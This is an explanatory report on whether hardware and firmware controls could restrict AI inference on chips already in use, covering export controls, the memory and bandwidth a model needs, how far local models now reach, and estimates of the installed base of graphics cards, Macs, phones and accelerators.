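# Whether hardware controls can restrict AI inference on chips already in use

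## Inference, chip firmware and the idea of hardware control

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its firmware that report, meter, slow or block what the chip does. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that starts it and runs its basic functions. Interest in these mechanisms comes from AI governance. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and chips cannot be copied the way data or code can, so they seem a good target for regulation. Most proposals concern chips in data centres and the training of very large models. A newer question is whether the same mechanisms could restrict people who run finished models on machines they already own, such as a gaming computer, an Apple laptop or a second-hand server.

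O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use the term broadly to cover network cards and switches as well as processors. They point out that a mechanism does not always require a new chip, because a change to firmware or drivers may be enough if the hardware already has the right security features. Such a change is the only way to add a mechanism to hardware already in use without opening the machine.

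### Running a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Its input and output text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The procedure uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

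Training sets a model's weights. The developer's software runs the model over enormous amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and it doesn't change the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it with no further contact with the developer.

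Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce one answer. In inference, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Training needs about 6N per token because it also involves calculating how to correct each weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, a size that hobbyists commonly run, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³, some 45 billion times as many.

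Existing rules measure the computation used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware-level mechanisms, notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. To use that much computation on inference with the 8-billion-weight model, a person would have to generate about 600 billion answers. A rule based on very large amounts of computation will therefore cover training runs and big commercial services but miss an individual running a model at a desk.

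Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for many tokens. The chip's arithmetic speed usually limits how fast prefill runs. The chip also stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them.

Decode produces new tokens one by one, because each depends on the one before. For every token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again (all of them in most designs, a selected part in others), and it does little arithmetic with each. Memory speed is therefore usually the limit for a single user. A provider that serves many people at once can share each fetch among them, which a person alone with a downloaded model cannot do. A control that limits only arithmetic, such as a cap on operations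 per second, would slow prefill well before it slowed decode.

### What happens when a chip starts

When a processor powers on, it first runs a few instructions that its maker fixed in the silicon. These load the firmware, which on a graphics card initializes the memory and sets clock speeds and power limits. The driver is a separate program in the computer's operating system that translates applications' requests into commands for the chip. An owner who controls the operating system can generally replace or alter the driver, so a restriction that exists only in the driver depends on the owner's cooperation. Firmware is harder to alter, provided the chip verifies it.

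The check relies on a digital signature. The chip's maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and places a matching public key in the chip. To sign a piece of firmware, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file, and changing a single bit makes the check fail. Secure boot performs this check during start-up, so the chip runs only firmware signed by its maker. Ansari describes this arrangement on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator (a server chip for training and running AI models), where all the start-up checks depend on keys fused into the chip at manufacture.

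A valid firmware signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly those bits. The firmware may still have flaws or be out of date. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so chip makers add rollback protection, a one-way counter that stops a chip from returning to older firmware. The signature also doesn't show which programs run afterwards, and a chip with genuine firmware can run any model its owner loads.

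A chip can also sign a record of the firmware it has loaded, which is the basis of remote attestation. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues set out, the device signs the record with its own private key, and an outside party uses the public key to confirm that the record came from that device.

All of this is ordinary technology. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives three examples: the iPhone prevents users from installing unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The iPhone's restriction is the closest of these to a control on local inference because the device itself enforces it, but Apple built it in before selling the phones.

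### From export controls to chips that enforce them

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave weapons development, military decision-making and human rights abuses as the reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created two categories of controlled goods: 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporting these to China required a licence, and officials would refuse most applications by default.

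A rule like this governs what sellers may ship but cannot control a chip after it has been shipped. Ansari notes that the controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the same criticism of enforcement in January 2024 and proposed building the rule into the chip.

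The core of the CNAS proposal is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, current firmware and, where the law required one, a current operating licence, and would stop the chip from working if a check failed. The first use would be export control, and the module might later support agreements on large-scale training and deployment of AI. CNAS wanted the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips. It saw a limited role for them on consumer graphics cards only if the government also began to control exports of those cards, and even then it would have preferred chip firms to make the two product lines more different. It also cautioned that commercial versions of these security features generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that hardening them would take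 18 months to four years.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same year. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions to exempt items that would otherwise fall under 3A090 and 4A090. That wording implies that a firm could sell a chip the rule would otherwise restrict, provided the chip carried a control. Ansari describes two such controls from the report. Under offline licensing, a chip whose licence has run out falls to 1 per cent of its performance. The "fixed set" would give a chip fast connections only to a pre-authorised group of other chips, so that buyers could not assemble a cluster for a large training run.

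There were good reasons to target data-centre chips. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule for them need not affect much else. The same researchers consider it more feasible and more desirable to govern a few large developers than the many small users of AI hardware. Extending the idea to local inference gives up both advantages, because the hardware is in homes and offices and a chip that runs a language model may also be used for other work, such as rendering video.

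American proposals still focus on advanced chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft bill on data-centre chips that explicitly excludes consumer hardware and avoids language suggesting a mandatory kill switch. The Chip Security Act, still pending in November 2026 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would make chipmakers track advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, told reporters that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence.

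### Why inference has come into view

A company that hosts a model for its customers can see their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Ansari observes that cloud providers can cut off a customer but cannot stop computing on the customer's own premises, and that a developer who has released open weights cannot recall or patch them.

Suppose governments agreed to limit either the misuse of AI or the delegation of work and decisions to it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one kind of misuse, in which someone quietly repurposes powerful graphics processors (GPUs) for cyberattacks or writing malware, and the chip holds no trustworthy record of its use. On delegation, O'Gara and colleagues list people handing decisions to AI to stay economically or militarily competitive as one possible route to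 a loss of control. Governments could enforce either agreement against the companies that host models, but no provider could see what a firm did with a downloaded model on its own servers. Enforcing the agreement there would require another method, and controls on the chip are one candidate.

A threshold on training also does not account for the gains users can get from a finished model by letting it reason longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Yet Ansari finds that most hardware mechanisms were designed for training, and that nobody has produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference computation.

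The objections to hardware controls are serious, and they get stronger as the controls extend to more ordinary hardware. Ansari cites work by Puri, who accepts that models far below the legal thresholds can be dangerous but warns that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns of capture, in which whoever runs the controls could use them to watch legitimate research, hold down commercial rivals or deny computing to political opponents. These worries already arise with data centres, which companies run under contract and law, and a control on home computers would extend them to private life.

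### What "restrict" can mean, and on which hardware

Much confusion comes from using one word for four different things.

Blocking means keeping the chip from running the model at all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks inside a chip would each check for current authorisation. Blocking a gaming card this way would stop games as well as the model. Blocking only AI would be less disruptive, but it depends on workload recognition, or inferring from a chip's activity what kind of program it is running.

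Metering means counting the work a chip does and perhaps capping it. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering when the chip's owner wants to cheat.

Slowing a chip leaves the model working, but more slowly. If both arithmetic and memory were cut to 1 per cent of normal speed, a model that used to produce 50 tokens a second would produce one every two seconds. Limiting the connections between chips also counts as slowing, though it does not affect a model that fits on one card.

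Detection means learning that inference is happening without interfering with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs* explores four measurements for remotely inferring how heavily a GPU is working, without trusting the GPU itself. Finding that a chip is busy is much weaker than finding that it is running a language model, and either finding matters only if someone can act on it.

The hardware falls into three groups, according to what its maker can still do to it. Recent data-centre accelerators have secure boot and their own keys, so new signed firmware could add a control if the owner installed it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* refers to an earlier proposal by the same researchers for such a firmware off-switch. They considered it the fastest option to deploy but vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks.

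Consumer chips (processors sold to the public in graphics cards, laptops, desktops or phones) and legacy chips (working chips made without the control under discussion) form another group. A control on these chips can use only the checks that the maker included, and the chips have a great many owners. The last group consists of chips not yet made. Designers can add any protections they can build, but those protections don't restrict anyone who keeps using an older chip.

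A person who finds a model blocked on one machine can try it, or a smaller model, on a machine in another group. Whether hardware controls can restrict local inference therefore depends on which mechanism reaches which group of hardware, and when.

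## How much hardware a model needs to run

Running a model takes memory to hold its weights, bandwidth to read them, and computing power to apply them to the text. Short formulas give the amount of each and show which machines a control on local inference would have to cover.

### Memory and quantisation

The weights occupy this many bytes:

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, a common precision for published models. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB. Quantisation can make the model fit by storing each weight in fewer bits. The software divides the weights into small groups, stores one scale for each group and rounds every weight to one of a few levels. At 4 bits per weight, there are 16 levels and the model takes 16 GB.

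Real files are a little larger because the scales take up space and some software keeps the most sensitive layers at higher precision. Pinggy, a company whose service puts home servers online, gives 0.5 to 0.6 GB per billion weights at 4 bits in its guide *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026).

Quantisation can shrink a model only so far before its accuracy drops sharply. Pinggy reproduces test results for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model of about 750 billion weights from the Chinese developer Z.AI. The model's top-1 accuracy, meaning how often its first choice is right, was 95.8 per cent at 5 bits and 94.3 per cent at 4 bits, but fell to 78.5 per cent at 2 bits and 72.6 per cent at 1 bit. Someone with too little memory to run a model at 4 bits will therefore usually do better with a smaller model than with a more compressed copy of the large one.

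The chip also needs room for the intermediate results that it keeps for each token of text. In every layer that compares the current token with earlier ones, it stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. For an ordinary design, this cache takes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba with 36 layers, 8 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes about 0.15 GB for 1,024 tokens and 4.8 GB for 32,768. The weights take 2 GB at 4 bits, so the cache for a long document can take more than twice as much memory as the weights. Newer designs have smaller caches. In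 Google's Gemma-3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers keep only the latest 1,024 tokens, so the cache for a 32,768-token text takes 0.8 GB.

### Speed

Because the chip reads the weights again for every new token, memory bandwidth (the number of bytes it can read per second) sets a ceiling on decode:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, the chip reads the weights in use plus the cache so far. *RooflineBench* (2026), a method for measuring models on personal devices, counts the bytes the same way. With 32,768 tokens in its cache, Qwen3-4B has to read 6.8 GB per token, compared with 2 GB when the cache is empty, so its maximum speed drops by about 70 per cent.

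Measured speeds usually reach somewhat more than half of the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports tests of a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 4 bits on two Apple chips. The M3 Ultra, with 819 GB/s of bandwidth, produced 13.1 tokens a second against a ceiling of about 23. The M4 Pro, with 273 GB/s, produced 5.1 against about 8. A person reads roughly five or six tokens a second, so even the slower chip produces text almost as fast as a person reads it.

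*GreenBench* (2026) timed five smaller models on the M4 Pro and found that speed fell nearly in proportion to model size. The models also ran 1.5 to 2 times slower on 200-token answers than on 15-token answers, which the paper attributes to the growing cache. But at Qwen3-4B's rate, 200 tokens of cache add only 0.03 GB to a 2 GB read, so some other overhead is more likely the cause.

Decode speed depends much less on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Each token takes two operations for each weight in use, and *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) uses the same count to explain why decode is a memory problem. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) gives AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for small desktop computers, a bandwidth of 256 GB/s and a peak of about 14.8 trillion operations a second. That bandwidth would limit the 32-billion-weight model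 to 16 tokens a second, which takes about 1 trillion operations a second, or 7 per cent of the peak. Unpacking the quantised weights adds some work, but a regulator could still remove most of the chip's arithmetic capacity before decode slowed down.

Extra computing power speeds up prefill more than decode. Apple added matrix-multiplication units to its M5 chip and raised memory bandwidth by 28 per cent. In Apple's own tests, which Pinggy reports, the first token arrived 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner than on the M4, but later tokens came only 1.19 to 1.27 times faster, roughly in line with the increase in bandwidth.

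### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In most of its layers, a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 8 of 256 experts. The chip reads and computes with only the chosen experts, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory.

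The total number of weights determines whether a model fits in memory, and the number of active weights limits how fast it can run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights and takes 151 GB at 4 bits, but only 13 billion are active for each token. This design suits machines with plenty of memory but modest memory bandwidth, including several desktop computers now on sale.

### Three models on real machines

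The formulas give these figures for three typical models at 4 bits per weight, before the cache:

| Model | Memory | Read per token | Operations per token | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, dense | 16 GB | 16 GB | 64 billion | about 60 tokens/s |
| 30 billion weights, 3 billion active | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 6 billion | about 670 tokens/s |
| 1 trillion weights, 50 billion active | 500 GB | 25 GB | 100 billion | 40 tokens/s |

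The next table applies the ceilings to hardware that people could buy or order in autumn 2026. The Mac specifications come from Apple (2026), the RTX 5090's from Javat and Kazakov, and the other two from Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's GB10 is the chip in its small DGX Spark desktop.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | 32 billion, dense | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion, 50 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
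| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 112 tokens/s | 1,195 tokens/s | too large |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | 38 tokens/s | 409 tokens/s | too large |
| Nvidia GB10 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 17 tokens/s | 182 tokens/s | too large |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 16 tokens/s | 171 tokens/s | too large |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 75 tokens/s | 800 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s, on two machines |

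The dense 32-billion-parameter model needs a card with more than 16 GB of memory, which must hold the cache as well as the weights. An older RTX 4090, with 24 GB and about 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, is enough. Pinggy cites a measurement of 31.2 tokens a second for a model of this size on an M3 Ultra, about 60 per cent of the maximum speed that chip's memory bandwidth allows.

Mixture-of-experts models fall much further below the ceiling. Javat and Kazakov tested GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. The RTX 5090 produced 151 tokens a second with a 6-bit version. Apple's M3 Ultra and M4 Pro produced 55 and 54 with a 4-bit version, although the M3 Ultra has three times the M4 Pro's bandwidth. They suggest that when there is so little data to read, routing and the delay of each memory access limit the speed. The model used only about a fifth of the RTX 5090's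 available bandwidth, so a moderate cut in bandwidth might not slow it.

The trillion-weight model needs 500 GB, slightly more than the largest Mac can give its graphics processor. By default, macOS lets the graphics processor use about three-quarters of the 512 GB of memory, and the owner can raise that to around 472 GB with one command. Kimi K2.7-Code, a real model of this size with 32 billion active weights, takes 641 GB in the usual 4-bit format for Macs and fits on a single machine only at 3 bits or fewer. GLM-5.2, with 743 billion weights and 40 billion active, takes 418 GB and fits. Pinggy reports 17.7 tokens a second for it on the previous 512 GB Mac and estimates 26 on the new one. Nobody has measured the speed on the new Mac because Apple does not ship the 512 GB version until late October.

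Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* prices a 256 GB configuration at $11,299, up from $7,499 for its predecessor, and attributes most of the increase to the memory chip shortage and Apple's mark-ups.

A model that exceeds the available memory can still run, but very slowly. Javat and Kazakov compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to about 3 bits so that it fitted entirely on an RTX 5090, and it produced 46.5 tokens a second. At 4 bits, with a quarter of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, the speed fell to 2.3 tokens a second. Software can also read weights from disk as it needs them. Pinggy describes a 212 GB version of DeepSeek-R1 that ran this way on a computer with 120 GB of combined memory, at about 1.3 tokens a second. That is too slow for conversation, but it adds up to about 110,000 tokens a day, which is enough for someone who can leave a job running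 overnight.

### One model across several machines

Owners can also pool machines. The simplest method gives each machine a consecutive group of layers. The first machine processes its layers and sends the result to the second, which processes the next group. Only one list of numbers per token crosses the connection. A list of 7,000 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 14 kilobytes. At 50 tokens a second, the traffic is 0.7 megabytes a second, which a home network carries easily. Pooling gives a single user more capacity but no more speed, because the machines work in turn.

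To gain speed, the software has to split every layer across the machines so that they all work on the same token at once. The machines then exchange partial results at every layer, so connection delays add up with each token. Apple supports this on the Mac Studio through Thunderbolt 5 ports and RDMA, a technique that lets one computer read another's memory directly. According to Apple, four machines run inference up to three times as fast as one.

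In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling pooled the memory of several Macs to run models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, that would not run on one. Four Macs with 512 GB each would have 2 TB of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3, which is 1.56 TB and one of the largest open-weight models. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it as a commercial service.

Training across many chips needs very fast links, but inference can use ordinary ones if the model's layers are divided among the chips. This weakens any control that limits the connections between chips, such as the "fixed set" in RAND's report.

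### A million tokens and a training run

Generating a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations with the small mixture-of-experts model, 6.4 × 10¹⁶ with the dense one and 10¹⁷ with the trillion-weight model. The European Union's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations is 100 million times the largest of these figures.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the European Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. At 60 tokens a second, the dense model would need more than 800 years to reach that figure. Yet the same model produces a million tokens, or several thousand pages of text, in under five hours. To catch this use by counting operations, a control would need a limit so low that many games and video programs would also exceed it.

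### What local models can do

How much it matters that some models fit on one gaming card depends on how capable those models are. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming card, the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Two models in Epoch's data, both released in July 2025, are close to the smaller worked examples. Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 3 billion active weights, scored 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The dense EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75 per cent.

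Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. In Epoch's data, for example, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52 per cent to Claude's 77. The comparison also rests largely on exam questions and users' votes between chatbot answers, which are weak evidence about whether a small model can work through a long programming task.

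Small models have improved since then. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B needs 16.1 GB of memory when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, so it fits on a 24 GB card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 65 GB and fits on the desktop machines with 128 GB.

The best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The gap in score was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months.

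A lag measured in months can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another composite index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that account for much of Anthropic's revenue. By contrast, they think nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 467 GB, so it fits in the memory of a 512 GB Mac but leaves almost no room for the text it processes. One desktop computer can therefore hold a model capable of serious programming. The models that fit on a gaming card were about a year behind the frontier when Epoch last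 compared them.

### How fast the requirements fall

Most evidence on this trend concerns the price of inference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an Epoch estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with about 40-fold typical of the middle range. That range is too wide for planning, because over two years the price would fall 81-fold at the low rate and 810,000-fold at the high rate.

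The price of inference is also a poor guide to the hardware a home user needs. The same work cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for only a twofold drop over that period. The rest came from smaller models, better software, servers running closer to capacity and perhaps lower profit margins. Of these, only smaller models and better software help a person with one machine. Memory prices have since risen, which has raised the cost of local hardware.

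Hardware requirements are best compared between models that perform about equally well. Epoch lists the GPT-4 of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion weights, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, scored slightly higher both on GPQA Diamond and in users' votes. If the GPT-4 figure is right, the memory needed for this level of performance fell almost 70-fold in a year. Computation probably fell less, because GPT-4 may have used only part of its weights for each token. Many recent small models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more tokens to reach the same score.

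Ahmad Osman, who runs a local-AI business, predicted in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. He calls this forecast conservative, and it is slower than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch measured. Either pace would bring stronger models to cards that people already own and are slow to replace.

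### What still favours data centres

A data-centre accelerator is fast but poor value for a single user. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which argues for moving AI work onto local devices, compares a 70-billion-parameter model, quantised to 4 bits, on a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip and on Nvidia's H100. The Mac generates 10 to 11 tokens a second. The H100 generates about 90, but it costs twenty times as much and uses forty times the power.

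Sharing each read of the weights among many users reverses this. With twenty users, the H100 could produce up to 1,800 tokens a second in total from the same memory traffic, unless arithmetic or the users' caches limited it first. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) concludes that Apple's advantage in energy per token largely disappears when large Nvidia processors serve many requests at once.

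Some software methods also work better on servers. In speculative decoding, a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Published tests, mostly on server processors, report speeds two to six times higher. Yemets and colleagues tried six versions on two Apple chips with a 4-bit model, and all of them slowed decode, by 9 to 70 per cent. Local machines can still gain from other methods, since discarding less useful parts of the cache made the Macs up to 1.75 times faster.

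Local hardware processes long prompts slowly, which is a problem for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting errors. According to Pinggy, coding agents routinely resend tens of thousands of tokens at each step. The M3 Ultra processed prompts for GLM-5.2 at 214 tokens a second, a rate at which a 60,000-token prompt takes almost five minutes. Apple claims up to four times that speed for the M5 Ultra, which would still take more than a minute. Keeping the cache from one step to the next avoids much of the repeated processing. In a conversation that Yemets and colleagues measured, it cut the time for the ninth turn by 57 per cent. However, it works only while the earlier text stays unchanged, and the cache occupies memory throughout.

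Running large numbers of agents takes even more hardware. A thousand agents that each produce 20 tokens a second produce 20,000 in total. If GLM-5.2 ran at 26 tokens a second on each Mac, that would take about 770 Macs. Running several agents on each Mac at the same time would lower that number, but Macs have less spare computing capacity for this than server chips do. Anyone running agents on that scale with the strongest open models has good reason to use data-centre accelerators, which most proposals for hardware controls already cover.

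## Which chips are already in use and what they can enforce

A control on chips already in use depends on how many there are, who owns them and which security features their makers built in. Nobody keeps a register of working chips, so estimates of the installed base (all chips of a kind sold and still working) rely on shipment figures, surveys and company statements. Some of these estimates are rough.

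### Graphics cards

Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). They had shipped 12.5 million the quarter before, the most since early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) gives Nvidia about 90 per cent of that quarter's desktop cards, AMD 8 per cent and Intel 2 per cent. Nvidia also shipped about 6.1 million graphics chips for laptops and compact computers, a market that AMD and Intel have left.

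The number still in use is less certain. HotHardware's *Intel Arc Captures Discrete GPU Market Share Amid Panic Buying Spree* reports that Jon Peddie Research forecasts an installed base of 152 million desktop cards. Kundu (2025), in *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share*, reports that the forecast is for 2029, with a decline of 0.7 per cent a year from 2024. If that rate applies to the installed base, about 155 million desktop cards were in use in 2026, equal to three and a half years of sales at the recent rate of around 45 million a year. Three and a half years of laptop chip sales at 6.1 million a quarter would add 85 million, for a total of about 240 million.

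This is probably an underestimate, because many cards last longer than three and a half years. The RTX 3060, which Nvidia launched in early 2021, was still among the most common cards in November 2026. Nvidia claimed in January 2024 that more than 100 million computers had RTX chips (its cards with matrix-multiplication units, on sale since 2018).

The best evidence on memory is a monthly survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. The shares below come from IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The last column multiplies each share by 240 million cards, which assumes that Steam's users resemble other owners.

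| Memory on the card | Share, November 2026 | Change from October | Estimated cards in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | up 8.1 points | 84 million |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | up 7.9 points | 50 million |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | down 9.3 points | 41 million |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | down 3.1 points | 6 million |

Purchases cannot explain changes this large. A fall of 9.3 points would mean that 22 million 16 GB cards had disappeared in a month, when the whole industry sells fewer than 4 million desktop cards a month. GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* gives the likelier explanation, that Steam's owner, Valve, changed how it sorts the data. IT之家 instead attributes the shift to the spread of new mainstream cards.

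Earlier figures have problems too. According to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026), Valve admitted that the survey had misreported the memory of some cards. It also began to record only the graphics chip with the most memory in computers with several. A basic graphics chip built into the main processor borrows ordinary memory, so it can appear to have more than the separate graphics card. This may partly explain the rise in the 16 GB share from 6.8 per cent in August 2025 to about 26 per cent in July 2026, reported in TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular* (2026). HotHardware's *Steam gaming standard shifts* also suggests that a quirk of the survey may be responsible, since older and cheaper cards dominate on Steam.

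The number of 16 GB cards would be about 16 million based on the August 2025 share, compared with 41 million based on the November 2026 share. Either way, tens of millions of cards have 12 GB or more, and several million have 24 GB, enough to hold a dense 32-billion-weight model comfortably.

### Ordinary computers, Macs and phones

A computer can also run a model on its main processor, using main memory. In the same Steam survey, 37 per cent of machines had 32 GB of main memory and 41 per cent had 16 GB. Main memory in a recent desktop computer typically supplies about 90 GB/s. The 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model reads 1.5 GB per token, so such a machine can generate at most 60 tokens a second with it. Even a third of that speed is faster than most people read, and a control in the graphics card would not affect a model running on the main processor.

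Most personal computers have no separate graphics card. IT之家's *全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026) reports shipments of 72.8 million graphics chips for PCs in the third quarter of 2026, most of them built into main processors. Manufacturers market many of these computers as "AI PCs", meaning that they have an extra processor for neural networks. Microsoft's Copilot+ label requires that processor to reach 40 trillion operations a second and the computer to have at least 16 GB of memory. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so a count of AI PCs would miss many older computers that can run the same models.

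Apple has not published unit sales of Macs since 2018 and gives no breakdown by memory. If it has sold 20 to 25 million a year since it introduced its own Mac chips in late 2020, the total is 120 to 150 million. Entry-level models had 8 GB of memory until 2024, when Apple raised most of them to 16 GB. Machines with 64 GB or more, which can hold much larger models, are expensive and presumably a small minority. Steam's survey is little help, because Macs make up only 2.25 per cent of the machines in it and few people buy them for games.

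Phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. Recent expensive phones have 8 to 16 GB of memory, enough for a language model with 4 billion weights. Smartphones are by far the largest group of devices that can run language models, but they can run only small ones.

### Data-centre accelerators

Epoch AI estimates data-centre capacity from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold accelerators equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in total. A chip's H100 equivalent is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. An early entry in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts about 148,000 of Nvidia's older A100s as 47,000 H100s, or roughly a third of an H100 each. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

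Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon. The total includes retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that these probably make little difference.

The 15 million figure dates from January 2026, and Epoch AI last updated its sales data in November. The stock has grown since. Jon Peddie Research found that shipments of data-centre graphics boards rose 29 per cent in the third quarter.

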